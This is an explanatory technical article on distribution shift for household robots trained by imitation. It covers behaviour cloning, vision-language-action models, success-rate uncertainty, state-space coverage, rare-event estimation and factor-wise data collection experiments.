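# Distribution shift between training data and deployment for robots with very large state spaces

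## Robot policies, their states and their training data

Many of the robots that companies now build for household and kitchen work learn from recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. A computer stores the sensor readings and the person's actions, and a neural network learns to reproduce those actions. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the recordings and those the robot meets in use. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, calls it "virtually inescapable in real-world use cases".

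Suppose a company trains a robot to clear tables. Its staff record a few thousand examples in a handful of kitchens by steering the robot's two arms to put dishes in a tub and rubbish in a bin. The company then sends the robot to a kitchen it has never seen, where the table is higher, the plates are dark, low sun comes in through the window, and a child is still eating. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains its models on this chore. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), the company's report on one of those models, reports tests of the model on household instructions in four kitchens that were absent from its training data.

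### State, observation, action, policy

The state at time $t$, written $s_t$, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. In the new kitchen, it includes the angle and speed of every joint in the arms, and the position and tilt of every plate, fork and napkin. Some of it is invisible, such as the weight of the jug, the friction of a greasy plate, and whether the gripper's fingers are touching the rim. Lighting is part of the state because it changes the camera images, which affect how the robot moves. The state also includes what the people in the room are doing, since the child may reach for the glass the robot is about to lift. The state space is the set of all states the robot could be in.

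The robot observes the state only through its sensors, whose readings make up the observation, $o_t$. For π0.7, these are up to four camera images and the configuration of the joints. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact uncertain. A full milk carton and an empty one look the same, so two states that need different grips can produce the same observation. Memory and touch both help a little. π0.7 also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced a second apart, and a small push reveals how an object responds to force.

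An action, $a_t$, is a command to the robot's motors, such as a set of target joint angles. The policy, $\pi$, is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In general, it assigns a probability to each possible action, $\pi(a \mid o)$. An attempt at the task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$. A demonstration is a recording of an attempt in which a competent operator, usually a person, chose the actions. The recording contains observations rather than states, but most of the theory writes the policy as a function of the state, $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the formulas below do the same.

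The horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions in one attempt. Most of the robots that run π0.7 take 50 commands a second. The model predicts 50 commands at each decision, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the next prediction replaces the rest. Two minutes of table clearing therefore takes 6,000 commands and 240 to 400 decisions.

### Behaviour cloning

The standard way to get a policy out of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, break it into four steps: collect a dataset of demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (here a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$), choose a loss that measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and adjust the weights until the loss is small. *Data Quality in Imitation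 Learning* (2023) gives the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This loss is the average, over every recorded moment in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action the person took. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the moment adds about 0.1 to the total. If it gave 0.01, the moment adds 4.6. For a policy that outputs one movement with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise around it, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one.

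The sum runs only over recorded pairs. Suppose no glass in the company's recordings ever lay on its side near the edge of the table. Two policies could agree on every recorded moment, yet one would lift such a glass gently and the other would sweep it onto the floor. Their losses are identical, so the objective does not favour the first. What the robot does with the glass depends on how the network generalises from its training states to this one. Networks often generalise well to states close to the recorded ones, which is why behaviour cloning works at all, but the objective does not guarantee it.

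### The distribution in training and the distribution in use

A policy's state distribution makes this precise. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen all the actions up to then, and average over the attempt:

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t.$$

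So $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that the robot spends in state $s$ when $\pi$ is in charge. Write $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator and $\ell(s,\pi)$ for the policy's error in state $s$, such as the probability of choosing a different action from the demonstrator's. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right],$$

the average error over the states that the demonstrator visits. The owner of the robot lives with

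$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right],$$

the average error over the states that the robot itself visits.

Ross and colleagues hold the environment fixed, so their two distributions differ only because the robot acts differently from the person. Small mistakes can then lead to more mistakes, which a later section covers as compounding error. The table-clearing robot has also moved to a new kitchen. If we add the kitchen as a second subscript, training minimises error under $d_{\pi^*,\,\text{old kitchens}}$, but the owner experiences error under $d_{\pi,\,\text{new kitchen}}$.

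An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action in 2% of decisions when plates lie flat and in 40% when they are stacked. In the demonstrations from the old kitchens, stacks account for 1% of moments, so the average error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%. The new household always stacks its plates, and stacks account for 20% of moments there. The same policy, with unchanged weights, now has an error rate of 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 40%, or 9.6%, which is four times as high. The usual precaution of testing on held-out demonstrations would not have revealed the problem, because those from the old kitchens contain the same 1% of stacks.

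Gammelli and colleagues call this kind of mismatch covariate shift. They add that gathering data on every state a robot might encounter is impractical.

### Vision-language-action models

Most of the recent evidence on new kitchens comes from vision-language-action models. The first was Google's RT-2, from July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), describes how it worked. Google started from a language model that already accepted images. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model produced a string of eight numbers that set, among other things, the gripper's position, angle and opening. The robot moved a few inches and sent back a new image, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task. To collect the robot data, people teleoperated 13 robots in three test kitchens through more than 130,000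 demonstrations over 17 months.

This design is attractive because knowledge from the web can partly replace robot data. When told to move a can of Coke to Taylor Swift, the robot moved it to her photograph, although she did not appear in the robot data. It had learned her face from the web and the reaching movement from robot data. Similarly, the table-clearing robot might recognise a gravy boat that no demonstrator had touched, but it might not have learned a suitable grip.

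Current models keep this scheme but change the output stage. π0.7 has about 5 billion weights. About 4 billion belong to a vision-language model initialized from Google's Gemma 3, and 860 million belong to an "action expert", a smaller network that reads the larger one's internal signals and produces the 50-command chunk. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it into a movement in five steps. This lets it sample one movement when a task has several good solutions, as tasks often do. For example, a person may pick up a plate by its left or right edge. A network that outputs the average of the two movements will close its gripper on the middle, while one that samples can produce a grasp at one edge.

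The training objective is still behaviour cloning, but the model conditions on more information. It maximises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-k:t}, C_t)$, where $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of future actions, $o_{t-k:t}$ the recent observations and $C_t$ the prompt. Ai and colleagues add failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work to the clean demonstrations. They label quality, speed and mistakes in the prompt, then ask for top quality and no mistakes when the robot runs. They say this data widens the range of states the model trains on, since it contains messes that a careful demonstrator would never make.

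The word "pretraining" can refer to either of two stages of training. In the first, a company or its supplier trains the vision-language model on text and images, with no robot involved. In the second, roboticists train the combined model on a broad mixture of robot data covering many tasks. Some models are then fine-tuned, which means training them further on a narrow dataset, often for a single task. The Toyota Research Institute team, whose model has a smaller language component than a typical vision-language-action model, pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. For each real-world task, it then fine-tuned the model for 30,000 steps on that task's data alone, at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fifteen times smaller than in pretraining. The fine-tuned models matched models trained from scratch while using three to five times less task data. Without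 fine-tuning, the pretrained model was not consistently better than models trained from scratch. π0.7 does better without fine-tuning. It roughly matches its makers' specialist models at making espresso and folding boxes, though both tasks were in its training data.

These stages affect how a result should be interpreted. If the company fine-tunes on fifty demonstrations recorded in the customer's kitchen, the robot may well clear the table, but the kitchen is then part of the training data, so the test doesn't show how the robot performs in an unseen kitchen. A test is called "zero-shot" when the robot has no training data from the new setting. The term means little unless the reader knows whether the place, the objects, the task or the robot was new.

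### Success rates and their uncertainty

Researchers mostly report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task. Some instead report task progress, which gives credit for intermediate steps and is usually higher. When Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, it reached 85.6% task progress and an 80% success rate.

To test policies carefully on real hardware, the Toyota team ran each one 50 times per task and condition. The order was random, and the person running the trials did not know which policy was in use. An image overlaid on the camera view helped that person return every object to the same starting position for each policy. Scorers answered yes-or-no questions about each step. Many published results are based on 10 or 20 attempts under looser conditions.

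The observed rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and with few attempts it is a rough one. Say the robot clears the table in 14 of 20 attempts in the new kitchen. The Wilson interval, which *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) applies to its own robot trials, gives a range for the true rate. For $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, and with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its centre and half-width are

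$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

Here $k = 14$, $n = 20$ and $z^2 = 3.84$. The centre is (14 + 1.92) / 23.84 = 0.668. The half-width is (1.96 / 23.84) × √(4.2 + 0.96) = 0.187. The interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the robot may fail every second time or only one time in seven. More attempts narrow it slowly:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
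|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |

The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real attempts per condition, which gives a margin of error of at most ten percentage points either way.

Comparing two policies takes even more attempts. In a worked example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), yet there is still an 11% probability that the second policy is better. Distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 attempts per policy, by the textbook formula for comparing two proportions (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Hardly anyone runs that many on hardware, and the Toyota team warns of a significant risk that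 many robotics papers are measuring noise. The team adds that its own intervals don't account for the somewhat different policy that would result from training the same network again on the same data.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the situations of interest. Twenty attempts in one new kitchen measure performance only in that kitchen. The precision of a claim about new kitchens in general depends on the number of kitchens tested, which is usually very small. If a robot worked in four out of four randomly chosen kitchens, the same formula would give a range of 51% to 100% for the share of all such kitchens in which it works.

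## Why demonstrations cannot cover a large state space

A household robot can encounter an enormous range of states, and any dataset a company can afford contains only a tiny fraction of them. These claims are mostly arithmetic and well supported. People usually argue that demonstrations will therefore never be enough, because a policy is unreliable in states far from its data and a deployed robot will often fail. The prediction of frequent failure is less well supported, because the size of the state space does little harm if the robot spends its time in a small part of it that the demonstrations cover well.

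### Counting the states

Choose a resolution $\varepsilon$, the distance within which two states are similar enough to count as one. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of regions of that size that together contain the whole state space. If $d$ numbers describe a state, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, then cutting every range into intervals of width $\varepsilon$ gives

$$N(\varepsilon) \approx \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

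Describing the position and angle of one plate on a table takes three numbers. Dividing each number's range into ten parts gives 1,000 cells. Two plates give a million cells, and ten dishes, which take 30 numbers, give $10^{30}$.

Roboticists usually make a coarser count based on factors, which are the respects in which situations vary, such as table height, plate colour or lighting. If kitchens differ in 20 factors with 5 values each, there are $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, combinations (the formula above gives the same number for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $d = 20$). At 30 seconds per demonstration, recording each combination once would take some 90 million years without a break. The 130,000 demonstrations behind RT-2 would cover at most one combination in 730 million. A demonstration passes through hundreds of states, but the table height and plate colour stay the same throughout,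 so it covers only one combination.

Every cell needs its own demonstration only if the policy generalises no further than one cell. How far it can generalise depends on how quickly the right action changes from state to state. Suppose the right action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the policy's action by at most $L'$. If the policy's error in a recorded state is $e$, its error at distance $r$ from that state is at most $e + (L + L')r$. This bound can guarantee a small error near the data, but it weakens with distance until it guarantees nothing. Contact makes $L$ large, because a difference of a few millimetres can determine whether the fingers close on a plate's rim or push the plate away. In the worst case, the amount of data needed by a learner that assumes only this kind of smoothness grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$. Real policies may do better or worse than this, and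 the next section reports how much performance they lose under each kind of change.

None of this gives a failure rate, because most of the $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ combinations may never occur in any home. To know how often the robot will be in unfamiliar states, we need the probability of states far from the training data under the deployment distribution.

### Rare events

If a situation occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes (attempts at the task) and episodes are independent, the probability that $n$ recorded episodes all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. For a situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a dataset of 10,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of containing no examples. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 episodes, and even then the dataset may well contain only two or three examples. In deployment, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each clear three tables a day will encounter the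 situation about once every three days.

One such event hardly matters to one household, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring in 1 of every 10,000 episodes and never two in the same episode, so that one episode in ten contains one of them. After 10,000 recorded episodes, about 368 kinds are missing from the data, and the next episode has a 3.7% chance of containing one of those. A robot that clears three tables a day would meet one about every nine days. Ten times as much data would nearly eliminate these gaps.

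Now suppose the same one-in-ten share consists of a million kinds of odd episode, each with a frequency of 1 in 10 million. Even after 100,000 recordings, the chance that a new episode is of an unrecorded kind would be 9.9%. The value of more data therefore depends on how many kinds of odd episode there are, which nobody knows in advance.

Statisticians call the probability that the next observation is of a kind absent from the sample the missing mass. It might seem impossible to estimate from the sample itself, but there is a simple way to do it. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, traces the method to Alan Turing's team, which found it while breaking the Enigma code. The Good–Turing estimate is

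$$G = \frac{K_1}{n},$$

where $K_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample. Maurer's example is a traveller who has had six sightings of zebras, three of elephants and one of a lion. The estimated probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is 1 in 10.

The estimate works by leaving out one episode at a time and checking whether any of the others is of the same kind. The share of episodes with no match shows how often a new episode would be of a kind missing from a dataset of nearly the same size. If 400 of the company's 10,000 episodes each contain something that occurs nowhere else in the data, about 4% of future episodes will contain something the dataset lacks.

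With $n = 10{,}000$ episodes, the missing mass itself varies little from one dataset to another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the same estimate to facts in text, shows that the probability of the missing mass exceeding its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. For an excess of two percentage points, this bound is 1.8%.

Robot states rarely repeat exactly, so each recorded state would count as its own kind. Maurer's version replaces "the same kind" with "within distance $r$". The estimate becomes the share of samples farther than $r$ from all the others, and its root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{7/n}$, or 2.6 percentage points for 10,000 samples. Maurer also analyses a one-sided check that a company could run while collecting data, which measures the share of the latest $m$ episodes that were farther than $r$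 from everything recorded before them. The probability that the true missing mass exceeds this share by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-mt^2/2}$. With 2,000 recent episodes, the probability that it exceeds the share by more than 5.5 percentage points is below 5%.

An estimate of the missing mass that is off by a few percentage points is good enough when the missing mass is 20%, but it cannot distinguish a robot that meets something new in 1 episode in 1,000 from one that does so in 1 in 100,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator achieves small relative error for every distribution. A more serious limit is that all these results assume the next episode comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Recordings from the old kitchens therefore support an estimate of how often the robot will meet something new in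 those kitchens, but not in the new kitchen.

### Support and density ratios

For the new kitchen, we need to compare the state distribution behind the training data, $d_{\text{train}}(s)$, with the one in deployment, $d_{\text{use}}(s)$. The support of a distribution is the set of states it can produce. The weakest definition of coverage requires the support of $d_{\text{use}}$ to lie inside that of $d_{\text{train}}$, so that every state the robot can meet was at least possible during data collection. Even a state with a training frequency of one in a billion counts as covered under this definition.

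The density ratio is a finer measure:

$$w(s) = \frac{d_{\text{use}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}.$$

It gives how many times more common a state is in use than in training, and it is infinite where the training distribution is zero and the deployment distribution is not. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, call the ratio $B$-bounded if it is at most $B$ everywhere. $B = 1$ means no shift at all. A finite $B$ limits the damage, because

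$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{use}}}[\ell(s,\pi)] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{train}}}[w(s)\,\ell(s,\pi)] \le B\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{train}}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

In the earlier example of stacked plates, the ratio is 20 for stacks (20% of moments in use against 1% in training) and about 0.8 for flat plates. The bound allows an error of up to 20 × 2.4%, or 48%, but the actual error was 9.6%. The bound is loose because it covers the case where all of the policy's mistakes fall on stacks.

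A large ratio also increases the amount of data needed. Ma and colleagues study kernel ridge regression, a classical method for fitting smooth functions. In the simplest case, the part of its error that comes from having a limited sample grows in proportion to $B/n$, so offsetting a ratio of 20 takes roughly 20 times as much data. They prove that no other method has a substantially better guarantee across all problems with the same $B$. Neural networks learn differently, but the same reason applies to them, since a dataset has few examples of states that are rare in training.

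Requiring a finite $B$ can be too strict. Suppose table heights follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 cm in both training and deployment, and the averages differ by 1 cm. This shift is trivial, but the ratio $w$ grows without limit in one tail. For such cases, Ma and colleagues use the average of $w^2$ under the training distribution, which here is only 1.04.

Modest shifts in many factors multiply. If 20 independent factors each have some value that is 1.5 times as common in deployment as in training, the combination of all those values is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times as common. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves a related general result. The paper is about comparing treated and untreated patients, but the mathematics holds for any two distributions. If the density ratio stays between fixed limits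 as the number of variables grows, the average difference in means per variable must shrink to zero, unless the variables are so strongly correlated that nearly all the variation lies in a few directions. So a company that assumes a bounded ratio across hundreds of variables is assuming either that the new kitchen hardly differs from the old ones in a typical variable or that kitchens vary in only a few ways.

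Nobody can compute these ratios for camera images, so a practical method has to compare individual examples. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) classifies a test as in-distribution if some demonstration matches both its opening image and the actions it requires. If a demonstration matches only the actions, the test requires visual generalisation. If no demonstration contains suitable actions, it requires behavioural generalisation. Dark plates of a familiar shape are therefore a visual change, while a higher table is a behavioural one, because every recorded reach ends too low. The paper's software retrieves the most similar demonstrations and uses a vision-language model to compare them with the test. It classified 92.5% of cases correctly in one family of tasks and did worse where the visual differences were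 subtle.

### Covering only what a competent robot does

A robot could knock a jug off the table, or wedge its arm behind the fridge. A dataset that covered the whole state space would have to include such states, but a competent robot hardly ever reaches them. To make the distinction exact, let $\rho(s,a)$ be the distribution of states and actions in the data and $d^\pi(s,a)$ the distribution that policy $\pi$ produces, and define

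$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}.$$

Full coverage means that $C^\pi$ has a finite limit across all policies. Partial coverage requires a finite value only for the demonstrator, $\pi^*$.

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, prove that partial coverage can be enough. Their method, MILO, starts with a small set of expert demonstrations and a large set of recorded transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed), which may come from a much worse policy. It fits a model of how actions change the state and estimates how wrong the model could be at each point, $\sigma(s,a)$. It then searches for a policy that behaves like the expert inside the model, with a penalty for entering regions where $\sigma$ is high. With high probability, the resulting policy's total cost exceeds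 the expert's by at most

$$8T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\left[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\right] + 2T\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{2n_e}},$$

where $n_e$ is the number of expert examples, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of cost functions under consideration and $\delta$ sets the confidence level.

The left-hand term averages only over states and actions that the expert produces, so large model errors elsewhere do not loosen the guarantee. Under partial coverage, that term shrinks towards zero as the number of transitions grows. The rest of the bound grows in proportion to the horizon $T$, whereas the corresponding guarantee for behaviour cloning grows with $T^2$, for reasons given in the later section on compounding error.

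In a test on a simulated humanoid, MILO successfully imitated the expert using 100 expert examples and a million transitions from a policy about 46% as good as the expert. Behaviour cloning on the 100 examples alone failed.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the true dynamics are among the models considered and that $\sigma$ never understates the model's error. For a finite set of states, the number of transitions needed also grows with the square of the number of states, so the guarantee is useless with $10^{13}$ states. Chang and colleagues' version for continuous states replaces the number of states with the number of independent directions in which the data varies, which helps only if there are few such directions.

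Partial coverage does not solve the problem of the new kitchen either. Even a skilled person clearing the table there would encounter dark plates, low sun and a child at the table, and the old data may contain none of these states. Under the weaker condition, the company does not have to record disasters, but it still has to cover competent behaviour everywhere it sells robots.

### Effective dimension and symmetry

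The covering number overstates the difficulty if the states that matter have structure. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but if a fixed camera films a rigid plate on a bare table under constant light, three numbers determine the image. The images then lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the 150,528-dimensional space, and the number of cells needed to cover them grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^3$, where the exponent is the effective dimension. Maurer notes that the processes behind real data often have far fewer degrees of freedom than the space in which the data appears, an idea known as the manifold hypothesis.

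Symmetry reduces the count further. Ten identical plates can swap places in about 3.6 million ways without changing the task, which brings $10^{30}$ arrangements down to about $3 \times 10^{23}$. That is still far too many for demonstrations to cover. Low effective dimension describes images better than clutter, because ten loose plates can move in 30 independent ways. Ignoring irrelevant objects reduces the count much more. If only the plate to be grasped and its nearest neighbour affect the next movement, six numbers matter, and dividing the range of each into tenths gives a million cells. A policy gains from this only if training has taught it to ignore the other eight plates.

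### Collecting data one factor at a time

The most practical objection to the 90-million-year calculation is that a policy may be able to combine what it has learned about each factor separately. A policy that has learned to cope with a high table and, in other recordings, with dark plates may also cope with dark plates on a high table. If all 20 factors combine like this, the company needs only one demonstration of a basic set-up and one for each of the 4 alternative values of each factor. That is 1 + 20 × 4 = 81 demonstrations, or about 40 minutes of recording.

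How much data is enough depends on how many factors interact at once. If the right behaviour for a pair of values doesn't follow from the two values separately, the company must record the pairs as well, and likewise for triples. For 20 factors with 5 values each, at 30 seconds per demonstration, the totals are:

| Largest group of factors that interact | Demonstrations | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
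| None (every factor acts alone) | 81 | 41 minutes |
| Pairs | 3,121 | 26 hours |
| Triples | 76,081 | 634 hours |
| All 20 | $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 90 million years |

Each set-up would probably need more than one recording, though changing several factors in each recording could reduce the total. Still, the table shows that the number of recordings becomes impossibly large only if nearly all the factors interact at once.

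Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tested the idea on a robot arm that puts a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied five factors with four values each: fork type, fork position, container type, table height and table texture. They recorded 16 of the 1,024 possible combinations, with ten demonstrations of each. In one scheme, called L, each set-up differed from the basic one in a single factor. In another, called Stair, they changed one factor after another and kept the earlier changes, so the recordings contained a wider mix of combinations.

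The next tests used pairs of changes that were absent from the L data. A policy trained on the L data and BridgeData V2, an existing public robot dataset, succeeded in 59 of 90 attempts. A policy trained on BridgeData V2 and 160 demonstrations of only the basic set-up succeeded in 22 of 90, and one trained on the L data without BridgeData V2 succeeded in 28 of 90. The ability to combine factors therefore came largely from the earlier robot data.

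In two kitchens that were not in the new recordings, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, the L policy in 24 of 40, and the policy without variation in 1 of 40. The gap between Stair and L could be due to chance, but both outperformed the policy without variation by too much for chance to explain. However, two kitchens are a very small sample.

In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with a larger operation at ByteDance and used test results to choose which demonstrations to record. They recorded a few combinations of object texture and shape, tested the policy on all 16, added recordings where it did worst, and repeated the cycle. Seven of the 16 combinations were enough, and they extended the search to positions and lighting. Their policies reached roughly 85–95% success with 6,000 to 8,000 demonstrations, compared with about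 40% with 32,000 demonstrations that clustered around typical set-ups.

The headline saving of five to ten times comes from that comparison, which overstates the method's advantage because clustered data is a weak baseline. Compared with data spread almost evenly over the combinations, the saving was two to four times. More data also helped less as the number of factors grew. Doubling the clustered data for picking and placing cut failures by about 18% when only the objects varied, but by about 7% when positions and lighting varied too.

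*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) takes a related approach to dividing a fixed budget. It fits a curve of performance against the amount of data for each of up to eight factors, including lighting, camera position and table height, and uses the curves to decide which factors need more recordings.

### Where factors do not combine

Independence fails most clearly when two factors affect the same movement. In Gao and colleagues' fork experiment, the policy succeeded in 8 of 9 attempts with a new fork type and a new table texture, but in only 2 of 9 with a new fork position and a new table height. Position and height both change how the robot must reach, so combining them requires a grasp that no recording contains. When the team added demonstrations of taking the fork out of the container, all in the basic set-up, the policy also couldn't do this new task under the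 variations it had learned for the old one.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent factors, and they give an example from lighting where this assumption fails. A lamp on the right that points left lights the table, and so does a lamp on the left that points right, but a lamp on the left that points left leaves the object in the dark. Recordings of the two well-lit arrangements contain both positions and both directions, yet they don't prepare a robot for the dark one. Replacing the two factors with one, the direction of the shadow, solved the problem. Whether factors are independent therefore depends partly on how the engineers define them.

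Robots can also misinterpret instructions when features always occur together in the training data. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained six models in simulation on data in which each colour always went with one type of object, such as blue with stars and red with cups. They then told the models to grasp the blue cup in a scene that held only a blue star and a red cup. When a robot went for either object, it chose the one of the right colour 59% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. The models had no reason from their training data to prefer the noun to the adjective. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) cites earlier work that likewise attributes such shortcuts to too few combinations rather than too little data.

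Qi and colleagues then compared collection schemes on a real arm, using three tasks with 16 instructions each. Changing one factor at a time gave the worst results, with success rates of 23% to 38%. Random combinations gave 38% to 50%. A scheme that added recordings in which both factors changed together gave 54% to 67%. The tests included instructions from the training data, so schemes that recorded more of the 16 had an advantage. Even so, with 100 demonstrations, recording all 16 did much worse than the scheme with joint changes. Qi and colleagues attributed this to having too few examples of each instruction.

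Factor-wise collection also depends on a list of factors, and rare events are hard to list. Varying the listed factors can make a policy less robust to unlisted ones. Gao and colleagues tested a factor they had left out of their scheme by putting unfamiliar objects on the counter. Policies trained only on the varied demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts, while the policy trained only on the basic set-up succeeded in all 15. Policies trained on both the varied demonstrations and the public dataset also succeeded in all 15.

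## Which differences from training break a policy

How much a policy's performance drops in a new kitchen depends on what has changed. In controlled tests from 2025 and 2026, most policies handled dimmer light and new backgrounds, but many failed when the camera had moved, when the arm started from an unusual position, or when the instruction named a kind of object absent from the robot data.

### Four kinds of shift

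Four things determine how an attempt goes: the starting state, what the sensors report, the choice of action, and how the world responds. If we include the observations in the trajectory, its probability is

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(o_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid o_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Covariate shift changes which inputs the policy receives, while the correct action for each input stays the same. For example, the new household's plates are dark, but the robot should still grip them by the rim. A policy's own mistakes also cause covariate shift, and the next section covers how this happens.

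Changed dynamics alter the last term, so the same action has a different result. If the new table has a slippery top, a push that moved a plate two centimetres in the old kitchens may send it over the edge.

Sometimes the correct behaviour changes although the input does not. For example, the demonstrators may have thrown every paper napkin in the bin, while the family that now uses the robot composts them. More recordings from the training kitchens won't help, because they all show napkins going into the bin. The robot needs an instruction or a demonstration from the family.

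Changing a robot's body causes several shifts at once. With a longer gripper, the camera images show a different hand, the same joint angles put the fingertips somewhere else, and some of the old movements hit the table. Policies can sometimes still work after such a change, as π0.7 did when it folded shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data.

The previous section bounded the policy's error when the density ratio is limited. That bound holds only for covariate shift, because it reweights the policy's errors in training states, and this is valid only if the correct action in each state is still correct in the new kitchen.

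A shift from empty to full milk cartons is hard to classify. Suppose nearly all the cartons in the training recordings were empty, but full ones are common in deployment. In terms of states, which include weight, this is covariate shift, because heavy cartons have become more common but the right grip for them has not changed. However, the policy receives only images, and in terms of images the correct behaviour has changed, because the same image now requires a firmer grip. Recording more full cartons would be enough if the policy could observe the full state. A policy that relies on a single image would also need touch or memory, because the recordings would pair identical images with different grips.

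### Visual, spatial, object and language changes

Most benchmarks test covariate shift and classify it by what has changed. Low sun through the window is a visual change. A higher table, or a tub on the left instead of the right, is a spatial change. An object change can introduce a new instance of a known category, such as a mug with an unfamiliar handle, or a new category, as a gravy boat might. Wording the instruction as "bus the table" instead of "put the dishes in the tub" is a language change.

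None of the benchmarks in this section varies friction, weight or motor response as a controlled factor, so their results do not show how changes in dynamics affect policies.

### Measuring how new a test is

A kitchen can be new to the robot without being very different from the training data. RADAR, the retrieval software from Gao and colleagues, separates visual changes, which need no new movement, from behavioural changes, which require the robot to move differently. For the instruction "put the lemon on the plate", extra objects on the table are a visual change, and a lemon in a new place is a behavioural one.

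A vision-language-action model first turns the opening image and instruction of the test and of each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises them. The software retrieves the 20 to 50 recordings whose embeddings are closest to the test's. A vision-language model then compares each of these recordings with the test, factor by factor, and labels the difference. If any recording is labelled in-distribution, the test is classified as in-distribution. If none is, but at least one is labelled visual, the test is classified as visual. Otherwise, it is classified as behavioural.

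In networks trained on a lot of robot data, a change that required a new movement usually shifted the embedding further than a purely visual change did. Networks trained only on images and text distinguished the two kinds of change less well, so they more often missed the recording with the right movement.

The comparison stage makes more of the errors. Its accuracy was high for picking and placing, but at most 73% for unzipping a lunch bag and 64% for folding a dress. It missed differences such as a slightly rotated bag and a dress of a slightly different size, which can greatly affect how well a gripper works.

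Gao and colleagues also compared 35 tests from existing benchmarks with all of BridgeData V2, the public dataset from the fork experiment. The software found no recording with the right movement for any of them. For a private dataset of more than a million demonstrations, it reclassified some tests that researchers had called in-distribution, because people were standing in the background.

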